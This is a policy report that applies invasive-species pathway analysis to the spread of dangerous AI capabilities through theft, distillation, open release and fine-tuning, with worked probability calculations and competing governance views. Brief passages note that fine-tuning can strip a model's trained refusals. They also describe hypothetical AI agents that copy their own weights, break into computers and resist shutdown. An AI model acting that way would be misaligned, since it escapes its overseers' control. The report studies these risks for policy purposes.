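# How dangerous AI capabilities spread: a pathway-based risk analysis

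## Background on biosecurity's pathway method and on how AI models are copied

Plant-health and conservation agencies use pathway risk analysis to keep harmful organisms out of places they have not yet reached. Analysts pick a route, such as wooden pallets or the ballast water of ships, and work out which organisms could travel along it, how likely they are to survive and settle, and where along the route someone could stop them. NAPPO's *General Guidelines for Pathway Risk Analysis* (2012), the North American Plant Protection Organization's standard for Canada, Mexico and the United States, defines a pathway as any means by which a pest can enter or spread, which includes wind as well as trade.

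The method can also apply to dangerous AI capabilities, meaning AI abilities that would materially help someone cause large-scale harm, such as skilled hacking or assistance with biological weapons. These capabilities tend to appear first in a few companies' models and reach other people by routes that can be listed: theft or leak of a model, use of its answers to build an imitation, open release, and modification of released models.

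### Why agencies look at routes

Most quarantine rules and import restrictions are based on assessments of individual known species. Five plant-health bodies from Europe and North America described the weakness of this practice in Euphresco's *Assessment and prioritisation of pathways*, the report of a project that ended in 2018. Many insects and plant diseases do little damage where they evolved, because the local plants have defences against them and local predators and parasites keep their numbers down. Nobody has much reason to assess such a species until it reaches plants without those defences, and by then it is too late to keep it out.

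There are too many species to assess them all in advance. Haack, Hardin and colleagues (2022), in *Wood borer detection rates on wood packaging materials entering the United States*, report about 51,000 known species, most of them living in wood, in just two families of beetle. Inspectors can require heat treatment for a pallet without identifying the larva inside it.

One pathway assessment can also replace several species assessments for the same trade, but the Euphresco partners wanted to keep both kinds. World trade rules require import restrictions to be based on scientific evidence, and countries have no agreed practice for deriving restrictions from a pathway assessment. When the only concern is a single well-understood pest, a pathway assessment takes more work than a species assessment and produces unnecessary information. The data are also scattered, since air, sea and road carriers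 keep different records and no central register combines them.

According to *Invasion pathways at a crossroad* (2015), the governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main conservation treaty, agreed to identify, rank and manage invasion pathways by 2020. They have since set a target of halving the rate of introductions by 2030.

### The stages of an invasion and the weight of numbers

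Biologists divide an invasion into four stages. In transport, people carry an organism, knowingly or not, past a barrier that had limited its range, such as an ocean or a desert. Introduction is its arrival in the new place. Establishment means it breeds there regularly enough for the population to replace itself without newcomers, and spread is when that population expands outward. Many arrivals never establish themselves, and only some of the species that do go on to spread far.

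A propagule is whatever can start a new population: a seed, a mated female, a batch of larvae. Propagule pressure is the number of organisms that arrive and how often they arrive. If each infested shipping container independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of founding a population (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of *n* containers does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. With 10,000 infested containers a year, that is about 63%. Halving the number of infested containers lowers the yearly chance to about 39% and doubles the average wait for the first new population from one year to two. On a busy route, a partial control therefore mostly delays new populations rather than preventing them.

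Real arrivals are not independent. A lone beetle may find no mate, so one large batch can pose a greater risk than many insects arriving separately, and repeated arrivals raise the odds that at least one comes in a favourable season. Researchers also cannot count the propagules on most routes. *Crossing Frontiers in Tackling Pathways of Biological Invasions* (Essl, Bacher and colleagues, 2015) lists ten quantities that a proper estimate would need, including the volume and frequency of shipments, survival on the journey and the ease of detection. Researchers know these for very few species, so most predictions use proxies for propagule pressure, such as the tonnage of imported plants.

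### Six pathways

The usual classification goes back to the ecologist Philip Hulme and colleagues, who in 2008 sorted the ways an alien species can arrive into six groups. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Pathways of introduction of invasive alien species, their prioritization and management* keeps these six groups and divides them further.

| Pathway | How the organism travels | Example |
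|---|---|---|
| Release | People set it free on purpose, for use in the wild | Fish for anglers; insects for biological control |
| Escape | People bring it in for a farm, garden, aquarium or laboratory, and it gets out | Carp from fish farms in the southern United States |
| Contaminant | It sits in or on goods that people trade | Fire ants in the soil that came with farm shipments from South America |
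| Stowaway | It rides on a vehicle, a container or packaging | Zebra mussel larvae in ballast tanks |
| Corridor | It moves by itself through a canal or tunnel that people built | Red Sea species that enter the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal |
| Unaided | It spreads naturally from a place where people had introduced it | Lantana, a garden shrub whose seeds birds carry |

The categories matter because different people could act on each one. An agency can refuse a permit for a release, but to control stowaways it has to regulate the ships that carry them.

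Real cases can be hard to assign to a single row of the table. A species found at the far end of a canal may have arrived on a hull, in a ballast tank or by swimming. Essl and colleagues found that, for accidental arrivals, database editors often assign the most likely pathway afterwards, based more on assumptions about the species than on hard evidence. Researchers also disagree about the last two rows. One group proposed counting species that arrive by corridor or unaided as native. Hulme, Bacher and colleagues (2017), in *Blurring alien introduction pathways risks losing the focus on invasive species policy*, called the proposal unworkable and unwise.

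The six labels don't show whether an organism is new to a region or already present there. *Primary and secondary invasion pathways*, by Canavan, Avery and colleagues, makes that distinction separately. A primary pathway brings a species into a region that did not have it, and a secondary pathway then moves it within that region, which is called secondary spread. The zebra mussel entered North America in ballast water in the 1980s, then travelled between inland waters on the hulls, anchors and trailers of pleasure boats. Decades later it also turned up in pet shops across the United States, inside ornamental balls of algae from Ukraine.

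Where the boundary lies depends on who is managing the problem. A beetle that moves from France to Germany crosses a national border but stays inside the European Union. The distinction matters in practice because regulators don't watch the two kinds of pathway equally. They can check the records of importers and shipping lines, but there are none for a family carrying infested firewood in the car. Canavan and colleagues disagree with researchers who think secondary pathways need little attention as long as countries prevent introductions. They argue that new establishments keep increasing worldwide with no sign of levelling off, and that most introduced species still occupy a small part of the range they could fill.

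### A pathway risk analysis, step by step

NAPPO divides the work into four stages: initiation, description, assessment and management. Wooden packaging makes a convenient example.

At initiation, the analysts name the route, the area they want to protect and the stretch of the route they will study. They also name the pests if they can, but they may go ahead without a list if other data give reason to expect that some pests use the route. For packaging, they might name the route as pallets, crates and bracing timber in sea containers bound for the United States, and the pests as any insects that bore in wood. If the analysts can't identify a plausible risk, they record that and stop, but if they only lack information, they record the gap and continue.

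In the description stage, analysts gather facts about origins, destinations, transit countries, volumes, seasons, and usual trade practices. Some analyses stop there because a government may want only a list of entry pathways.

Analysts map the route, usually as a flowchart, and follow the pest along it. They start with an estimate of how common the pest is at the origin and assess whether each event raises or lowers that number. To invade, the pest must be in the shipment, survive the voyage, pass the border, get out, establish and spread. The probabilities of these events together give the likelihood of an invasion. Analysts may assume the initial prevalence but not the chain of events. When there are many pests or little is known about them, analysts pick representative species for groups with similar habits.

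The map also shows the control points, the places where someone applies or could apply a measure. The Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, has drawn such a map for wooden packaging. It marks the repair of damaged pallets as a critical control point because repairers may use untreated wood. It also marks the storage of used pallets as a critical control point because insects can escape from pallets left in the open.

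The estimated risk can depend heavily on whether analysts count existing practices as part of the starting conditions. For example, packing houses routinely sort and clean fruit, which removes pests whether or not any regulation exists. NAPPO allows analysts to include this cleaning in the starting conditions, or to leave it out and then credit it as a safety measure. Readers need to know which option the analysts chose to tell how much protection a new rule would add.

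In *Pathway models for analysing and managing the introduction of alien plant pests*, Douma, Pautasso and colleagues (2016) sorted existing pathway models into four groups. The simplest models split a flow of infested material by fixed fractions at each step. The others add chance, or follow individual carriers and their interactions. Douma and colleagues concluded that the simplest models can still answer the main questions when time and data are short.

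Risk management begins with a decision on whether the risk is acceptable as it stands. If it is not, analysts estimate what a measure at each control point would achieve. They aim the measures at events along the pathway more than at the pest itself. They may also combine two or more independent measures, which plant-health officials call a systems approach.

### How well pathway controls have worked

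Wooden packaging has had an international treatment standard, ISPM 15, since 2002. Its drafters aimed to "practically eliminate" the risk from most quarantine pests. Under the main treatment, the wood's core must reach 56 °C for at least 30 minutes. The original alternative was fumigation with methyl bromide. A stamp on the wood certifies the treatment. The United States brought the standard into force in stages between September 2005 and July 2006.

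Measuring the effect requires an infestation rate, which ordinary port records can't provide because inspectors mostly search cargo they suspect and log only what they find. The United States also runs a monitoring programme that selects shipments at random and records the clean ones too. *Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15 on Reducing Wood Borer Infestation Rates* (Haack, Britton and colleagues, 2014) used the programme's records from October 2003 to September 2009. It excluded Canada, which was exempt, and China, which had been under a separate American treatment rule since 1998. The share of consignments with live borers fell from about 0.2% to about 0.1%, a drop of 36% to 52% depending on the date that divided "before" from "after" and on whether the sample included Mexico.

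Only one of the four comparisons reached statistical significance, even at the lenient threshold of 0.1. The counts were small, with even the comparison that had the most infested consignments including only 17 before the rule and 19 after. Still, the sample was large enough to give at least a 95% chance of detecting a 90% fall, had one occurred, so infestation was not nearly eliminated relative to its 2003 level.

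Haack and colleagues offer several explanations. Some insects may survive the heat. The US Forest Service's *Heat Treatment Kills Most, but Not All, Wood Borers in Wood Packaging Material* reports later experiments in which a few insects survived at 56 °C but none survived when the core stayed at 60 °C for 30 minutes. Treatment chambers have cold pockets, some firms stamp wood that they never treated, and insects can colonise treated wood that still has bark on it. The baseline may also be too low, because many shippers had switched to treated pallets before the American deadline. A survey in New Zealand in 1989–1991 had found live insects in 4.3% of consignments with wooden packaging. The drop from that rate to 0.1% exceeds 97%, but this comparison assumes that one country's survey of part-load containers is typical of the whole world.

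The follow-up study of 2022 extended the American records to 2020 and put China back in. Its detection rates, as percentages of consignments, were these:

| Cargo survey | 2003–2004 | 2005–2006 | 2007–2009 | 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wooden packaging | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| With Italian tiles | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| With perishable goods | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
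| General sea containers | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The overall infestation rate was 61% below its starting level in 2005–2006 but only 36% below it in 2010–2020, and the later reduction was just short of statistical significance. The early gain shrank even though the treaty members had tightened the standard in 2009 by requiring the removal of bark. General sea containers showed no significant improvement in any period. The rate for packaging from Mexico fell steadily, to 85% below its starting level. The rate for packaging from China did not change significantly, but its baseline was calculated from 159 consignments, of which two were infested, and already reflected the 1998 rule.

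Meanwhile, container traffic into the United States rose by 68% between 2003 and 2020, as Haack and colleagues note. A 36% lower infestation rate on 68% more traffic leaves the number of infested arrivals roughly unchanged (0.64 × 1.68 ≈ 1.08). The earlier study estimated that number at about 13,000 containers a year, based on an infestation rate of 0.1% and about 13 million containers with wooden packaging. So the rule may well have kept propagule pressure lower than it would otherwise have been, without reducing it in absolute terms.

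The ballast-water rules for the Great Lakes have a better record, after a poor start. Ships take on water for stability and discharge it, with whatever lives in it, when they load cargo. *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion in the world's largest freshwater ecosystem* (Ricciardi and MacIsaac, 2022) attributes 65% of the invasions in the basin since 1959 to this route. In 1993 Canada and the United States began to require incoming ships to swap freshwater ballast for seawater in mid-ocean, which was expected to purge or kill freshwater animals. *Bridging Troubled Waters* (Holeck, Mills and colleagues, 2004) reported that the apparent rate of invasion instead went up.

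The rule exempted ships that declared no ballast on board, and these were the majority. Their tanks still held on average 47 tonnes of leftover water and 15 tonnes of sediment, with live animals in both. Such a ship would unload at one port in the lakes, pump in water to replace the weight of the cargo, and discharge the mixture at the next port. Canada closed this gap in 2006 and the United States in 2008 by requiring all ocean-going ships to flush their tanks with seawater, and inspectors checked every ship.

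To test the effect of the change, Ricciardi and MacIsaac counted the non-native species newly discovered in the basin during three 13-year periods. Ricciardi gives the totals in an article for The Conversation, *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species into the Great Lakes*: 19 species in 1981–1993, with no regulation; 26 in 1994–2006, under the partial rule; and 4 in 2007–2019, under the strict one. The drop from 26 to 4 is about 85%. If discoveries were independent and came at a constant rate, a split that lopsided would occur about three times in 100,000. Changes in water temperature, search effort and ship traffic did not explain the drop.

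The design is limited because it compares one basin with its own past, and because a species that arrived in 2018 may have gone unnoticed when the count ended in 2019. But it measures the outcome that people care about, new species in the lakes, while the packaging studies measure only infested arrivals. The ballast rule also had advantages that the pallet rule lacks. Ocean-going ships reach the lakes through the St. Lawrence Seaway, which is a chokepoint, meaning a point on a pathway that few parties control and where they can stop or slow spread. An inspector can check the salt content of a tank on the spot, but a stamp on a pallet doesn't prove that anyone heated the wood. Far fewer ships also pass through the seaway than containers pass through American ports. But the ballast rule does nothing about animals that can still reach the lakes through the trade in aquarium pets, live bait and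 pond plants.

### What an AI model is and how people copy it

A large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, converts text into numbers and uses a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and there are often hundreds of billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the model's predictions. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, but the result is a set of files. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the files leaves the original in place, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and change it.

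The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send their requests to a service. The developer can filter those requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a better version later but cannot recall copies already in circulation, and filters on the developer's own service do not apply to people who run the model on their own computers.

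Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer asks the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer's model gains some of the stronger model's ability without the weights leaving their owner.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small dataset. People can do this if they have the model's weights or use a service that adjusts the weights for them. Fine-tuning can add an ability or remove a safeguard, such as a trained refusal to help with dangerous requests.

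## The pathways of AI capabilities and a worked calculation

### Matching the biological pathways to AI

Each of Hulme's six pathways for alien species has a rough counterpart among the ways people obtain AI capabilities. The matching in the table below is original to this report. Three earlier works compare AI with invasive species, but none sets out to classify the routes by which a capability passes from one holder to the next. *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025) draws on Florida's laws and bounty programmes against the Burmese python for ideas on regulating abandoned robots. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from ecological models. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* covers research on AI systems that could reproduce and evolve.

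| Biological pathway | AI counterpart | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A developer publishes a model's weights | The developer, before publication |
| Escape | Someone steals or leaks weights that the developer meant to keep | The developer's security staff |
| Contaminant | A dangerous ability comes inside a general model that people want for other reasons | The developer, during training and testing |
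| Stowaway | The ability leaves in a closed model's answers, and someone trains another model on them (distillation) | The company that sells the answers |
| Corridor | Resellers pass on access to closed models; hosting services store or run open-weight ones | The resellers and hosting companies |
| Unaided | People copy and modify a public model and pass the results on | Almost nobody |

Essl and colleagues group the biological pathways by mechanism: the import of a commodity, the arrival of a vehicle, and natural spread from a region where the species is already alien. This grouping fits AI capabilities fairly well. In the first three rows, the model itself is the commodity. In distillation, the weights stay where they are and only the model's answers move. The last two rows mostly concern movement after the first arrival.

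Release and escape are the most similar pathways, but they differ in whether the developer consents. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes access to models as a spectrum from internal use through hosted services and restricted releases to unrestricted downloads. The important boundary is public access to downloadable weights, because the developer can't control how the model is used after that.

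Some cases cross that boundary by accident. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA language model. Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms, according to Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*. The case is hard to file under one heading because the spread began as a restricted release and ended as a leak.

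The contaminant row describes what the cargo contains more than how it moves, so a single download can be both a release and a contaminant. Hacking skill is the clearest example. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that developers train models heavily on computer code and that training favours skills whose results a machine can check. A model that becomes good at writing and repairing software also becomes better at finding ways to break into it.

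Stowaway is the loosest match, because people who distil a model usually mean to, whereas mussels are carried in ballast tanks by accident. But both are hidden by ordinary traffic, since most distillation, like most shipping, is legitimate. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate's judiciary committee that AI companies routinely distil their own largest models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics distil commercial models for research. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also counts distillation within a company, or under a permissive licence, as authorised.

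Hulme and colleagues define a corridor as infrastructure without which the spread would not be possible. Resellers buy access to a closed model and sell it on, sometimes to customers whom the developer would refuse. Hosting services keep downloadable models online or run them for people who lack the hardware. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, has examined the supply chains that make unauthorised distillation possible, a case in which the stowaway pathway depends on a corridor. A host can still remove a model from a corridor, though often late. In 2022 people downloaded GPT-4chan, a model trained on racist hate speech, nearly 1,500 times before it was taken down.

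Birds carry lantana seeds, but today people do nearly all the copying of AI models. AI would spread unaided in the literal sense if a model copied itself. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, discusses future systems that might acquire computers, move their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Such a system could spread by the pathway in the table's last row without human help.

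### Two other ways to sort the routes

The researcher Ben Cottier drew up an earlier list for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies on models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3. Cottier asks by what final step an actor obtained an "artifact", which may be a model, a dataset, some code or an algorithm, after someone else already had it. There are six answers:

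- *Open publication*: the owners post the artifact or agree to its posting.
- *Leak*: someone makes it public without the consent of all its authors.
- *Theft*: someone takes it, for example by hacking or espionage.
- *Extortion*: someone forces the owner to hand it over.
- *Replication*: another group trains a model of the same design from scratch and comes within two percentage points of the original on the same tests.
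- *Incremental research*: another group changes an existing method slightly and produces something comparable or better.

The list separates leaks from theft, while the four pathways (theft or leak, distillation, open release and fine-tuning) combine them. The distinction matters because anyone can have the model after a leak, but perhaps only the thief has it after a theft. But Cottier counts a copy made from a model's outputs as a form of replication, which groups distillation with building a model without using the original's outputs. A company can act against distillation by closing accounts, but it has no such control over a rival's own training.

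Cottier also separates multiple discovery from the six. In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same result independently, probably from the same earlier work. This matters when estimating what a control achieves, because a group that was about to succeed anyway gains little from a stolen file.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge dissertation, uses the word "pathway" more broadly. It is about the assumption behind much AI regulation that dangerous models need huge, visible and expensive data centres. Five developments weaken this assumption, and their initials spell SHADOW (the O stands for open-weight).

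**Small models** need less computing power for the same ability. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubled about every 8.4 months (95% interval: 5.3 to 13 months) and a projection that the cost of training to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years.

**Hidden models** are those a regulator doesn't know about. They may fall below a reporting threshold, exceed it without being adequately reported, or be hosted in another country where users reach them through a private network connection. In 2024, an anonymous model briefly led a public ranking before it was identified as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

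**Augmented models** gain abilities after training, through better prompts, added tools or fine-tuning. Kembery cites gains equal to those from 5 to 20 times more training computation, for under 1% of the cost. He calls the prompts, datasets and other information that unlock such gains "capability keys".

**Decentralised processes** spread computing across many owners and locations. They were marginal when Kembery wrote. One marketplace offered 85 of Nvidia's A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400.

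**Open-weight models** are the fifth development and the only one that is a route in the biosecurity sense. Smaller models speed up independent development, and decentralised computing removes a chokepoint. Hiding affects whether anyone notices a capability's arrival, and Kembery concedes that it is not a technological pathway as such.

Through augmentation, a model that millions of people already have can become dangerous when someone publishes a better way to prompt it. A list of routes misses this because nothing new has to arrive. Kembery suggests thinking of a high-water mark instead of a frontier, since older models below that mark still matter.

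### A worked calculation

The fastest route determines when a capability first spreads. Suppose one company has a model with a dangerous capability and does not publish the weights. An outsider could still get the capability through theft, distillation or independent development. This example uses invented mean waits of 60 months for theft, 10 for distillation and 12 for independent development.

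Assume that the three waits are independent of one another and exponential. An exponential wait has a constant rate, so the chance of arrival in the coming month is the same however long the capability has existed. The rate λ is one divided by the mean wait, and the chance that a route has still not delivered after *t* months is e^(−λt). The capability stays inside the company only if all three routes fail to deliver, so the three chances multiply:

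e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) × e^(−λ₃t) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)t)

The result is another exponential wait, whose rate is the sum of the three rates. Here that is 1/60 + 1/10 + 1/12 = 0.2 a month, so the mean wait is 1/0.2 = 5 months. Closing a route removes its rate from the sum.

| Routes closed | Combined rate per month | Mean wait in months | Chance of arrival within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 5.0 | 91% |
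| Theft | 0.183 | 5.5 | 89% |
| Distillation | 0.100 | 10.0 | 70% |
| Theft and distillation | 0.083 | 12.0 | 63% |

Perfect security against theft would lengthen the wait by only about two weeks, because theft would have come first just 8% of the time (its rate divided by the total). Closing the distillation pathway would double the wait. Halving the distillation rate, to one arrival every 20 months, would lengthen the wait to 6.7 months, which is still longer than the wait if theft were eliminated.

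The value of closing a route also depends on which other routes are open. Stopping theft adds two months once distillation is closed, four times as much as when distillation is open. Even closing both routes does not extend the total beyond 12 months, because independent development continues.

Invasion biologists add up arrivals in a similar way. *Optimal spatial-dynamic management to minimize the damages caused by aquatic invasive species* (2018) models pests that travel between lakes on pleasure boats. In the model, the chance that a clean lake becomes invaded depends on the total number of contaminated trips expected from all other lakes and on how well the lake suits the species. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that the species with the highest impacts are, on average, associated with multiple pathways.

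### Where the calculation fails

A constant rate describes independent development poorly. With a mean of 12 months, it implies an 8% chance that a rival catches up in the first month, when the rival may not have started. If independent development instead took exactly 12 months and the other two routes stayed as they were, the mean wait would be 6.5 months with all three routes open, 7.0 with theft closed and 10.9 with distillation closed. The ranking of the routes stays the same, but closing distillation no longer doubles the wait.

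Some routes run in series, and their mean waits add up. A company that distils a rival's model has the capability, but the public does not until that company, or someone else, releases weights. If the first outsider to get the capability takes another 6 months on average to publish it, and nobody else publishes sooner, the public waits an average of 5 + 6 = 11 months. Closing the distillation route raises that wait by 45%, to 16 months.

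A thief may never publish the stolen model. If only one thief in ten did, theft would produce a public copy once every 600 months on average instead of once every 60, and would contribute little to public spread. But a government that steals a model and keeps it private may be the actor that most worries the developer, so an analyst must first specify whose access the calculation covers. It may also be impossible to tell whether a stolen model has stayed private or spread further. *The Closing Window* notes that authorities might be able to stop further spread from a limited group, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that no one had made more copies.

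Developers blocked from one pathway also switch to others. Suppose those who can no longer distil put more effort into their own research, which shortens the mean wait for independent development from 12 months to 8. Closing distillation then gives an overall mean wait of about 7 months instead of 10. Something like this has happened with computer chips. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes distillation as a partial way around those controls, since the distiller needs only access to a model's answers. Distillation only partly makes up for the missing chips because, as Anthropic has noted, it still takes substantial computing power at scale.

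The routes are also not independent. In March 2023 Stanford researchers built a model called Alpaca for under $600. They started from LLaMA, whose weights Meta had shared with researchers, and fine-tuned it on text from an OpenAI model. The project combined restricted release, distillation and fine-tuning. The researchers later took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for rebuilding it stayed public. Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the general process, in which the spread of datasets, tools and smaller models speeds up the spread of the larger model. In the arithmetic above, an event on one route would raise the rates on the others, so the true wait could be shorter than calculated.

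### Where the analogy breaks

**One public copy is enough for a model to become established.** Most organisms that arrive somewhere new die out. *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success* reports that 45.1% of plant species released on purpose went on to sustain themselves in the wild, compared with 25.9% of escapes from cultivation, 19.7% of stowaways and 17.2% of contaminants. These figures count species, many of which arrived more than once, so the odds for a single arrival are lower. Unlike a plant, a model file doesn't need a mate or a mild winter to survive. Once a model is public and a few people have saved it, further arrivals change little, so propagule pressure (the number and frequency of arrivals) matters only until the first success.

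Numbers could matter again if models began to spread by themselves. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of *N* AI agents that work together to break into computers and start more agents. In each round they succeed with probability p(*N*), which rises with *N* because they share discoveries. A success adds κ agents per existing agent, and each round a fraction μ drops out through detection, shutdown or lack of funds. The population grows only while p(*N*) is greater than μ/κ. If defenders remove 10% of agents a round and a success adds one agent for every two existing ones (both figures are invented), the agents must succeed more than 20% of the time. A small group may fall short and shrink while a larger group of the same agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka present their work as a toy theory, and it tracks only running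 agents. Copies of the weights could remain on someone's disk after those agents die out.

**Stolen or published weights arrive complete**, so an analyst doesn't have to estimate losses along the way, as one would for insects on a voyage. Distillation is less reliable and so closer to the biological case. IAPS notes that a stronger model's answers can interact unpredictably with what the weaker model already learned and do not always improve it. Fine-tuning may make a model more dangerous than the original. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from it, and setting a lower threshold for "dangerous" than for a closed model.

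**Opponents adapt.** Insects can evolve resistance over generations, but people who want a model can read the regulations and change accounts, countries or methods within days. Past interception rates are therefore a weak guide to future ones. Biosecurity faces some deliberate evasion too, as when some firms stamp pallets as heat-treated without heating them. Because opponents adapt, an AI pathway analysis has to specify an adversary as well as a route. Zhang proposes describing the adversary by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time.

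Whether a capability causes harm after it arrives also depends on the user's other resources, which correspond to the suitability term in the lake model. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder on which AI supplies some of the rungs. A model can explain how to enrich uranium, but the user still needs centrifuges. Weights that are nearly harmless in one person's hands can therefore be dangerous in those of an organisation that already has a laboratory.

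**Many people want the import.** Many biological introductions are also deliberate, so the contrast with AI is weaker than the pallet example suggests. *A Global Account of Established Non-Native Fish Species* classifies the introductions of 486 species as primarily intentional and documents unintentional introductions for 160. Escape from confinement makes up 60% of the known pathways of established alien species in Europe, according to *Developing a list of invasive alien species likely to threaten biodiversity*, and most escapes start with an organism that somebody wanted.

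The bigger difference is that heat can kill the beetle larvae in a pallet and leave the pallet usable. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws in software, so a developer who removes it from a model takes it away from both. Security teams therefore have a legitimate reason to oppose such a control, whereas almost nobody has one to oppose the heat treatment of pallets.

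## Three views on how to respond to spread

People who agree about how AI capabilities spread still disagree about what to do. Some want to guard the chokepoints, mainly model weights, advanced chips and access to closed models. Others expect most capabilities to spread within a few years despite any controls, and want to use that time to build defences. Still others want developers to keep publishing weights, because they think openness usually adds little danger and brings large benefits. Several authors discussed below also support measures favoured by a camp other than their own.

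### Hold the chokepoints

Nobody can recall published weights, so if evidence of danger emerges only after release, it is too late to use the most effective control, which is to keep the weights private.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for control. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a data company, when the paper came out. They expect states to deter one another, because a government that tried to dominate its rivals through AI would risk sabotage of its data centres. They also want to limit the capabilities terrorists can obtain, because terrorists are less predictable than states.

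Hendrycks and colleagues cite the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as their precedent, and credit export controls with helping to keep catastrophes rare. Governments restrict the key ingredients, such as enriched uranium, and rival states have cooperated on this out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, an American programme helped to contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China have a similar reason to keep AI chips away from terrorists.

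The plan focuses on chips because, unlike algorithms and data, they are physical objects that inspectors can count, and few companies can make the advanced ones. It cites a correlation of more than 95% between the amount of computation used to train a model and its scores on standard tests as a reason to expect that groups without many chips will lack capable models. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer. Trusted companies could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would then check the chips' locations against the records.

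The chips could also enforce some rules themselves. A chip could measure signal delays from several landmarks to work out which country it was in, and shut down if it was not allowed there. It could also stop working unless its owner regularly renewed an authorisation. The authors expect these features to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver, but not to end smuggling.

Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to secure model weights against well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders who might leak a model on principle. They call security against the most capable states implausible. It could take years, and it would drive away researchers, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the research staff at most American AI companies. They accept the risk that a rival superpower might steal a model, because they think publication may be far worse. Publication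 would also give the model to terrorists, whom they consider much more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches the abilities of an expert virologist.

Closed models need protection too, because a terrorist could open an account. The paper proposes combining trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal activity relates to weapons. Companies would also check customers' identities, so that a verified virologist could get help that an anonymous new customer could not. The paper favors liability over licensing for developers, because the best safeguards may change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. A developer would be presumed partly responsible for serious misuse of its model, which would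 give it a reason to keep improving its safeguards.

These controls don't have to be perfect to be useful, since slowing a fast route can delay spread more than closing a slow one. Chip controls can also slow independent development, which no company can prevent by protecting its own model.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argued for narrower controls in July 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He argued that banning Chinese models would do little to stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the likely misusers. Anthropic instead wants governments to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop industrial-scale distillation,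 and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei worries most about biology. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence could take years to deploy even if it went as well as the American covid vaccine programme. He wants tests before release, rather than assumptions, to determine whether a model poses this danger.

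The American government has also tried to control access and distillation. In June 2026 it issued the first export-control order aimed at specific AI models rather than chips, The Next Web reported. The order restricted access by nationality. Anthropic found that impractical to enforce on a shared cloud service, so it switched off two models worldwide, including Claude Fable 5. The company called the order disproportionate and said the capability in question was widely available from other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would review whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and could impose sanctions if they were, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* (2026).

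Anthropic's objection to the June order is consistent with its support for controls elsewhere. A control at a chokepoint has to cover everyone who offers the capability, and the June order applies to only one company's models.

### Prepare for spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner accepts most of the argument for control, including that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society is not ready. But she disagrees that a strict effort to stop the spread is the only way to manage the risk. She thinks such an effort would fail in the long run and damage freedom along the way.

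Her argument depends on which kind of target a policy has. A *frontier target* concerns the best models at the time, which keep getting more expensive to train. A *fixed-capability target* concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox. Preventing misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability target. A set level gets cheaper to reach over time, so a government has to watch more and more people.

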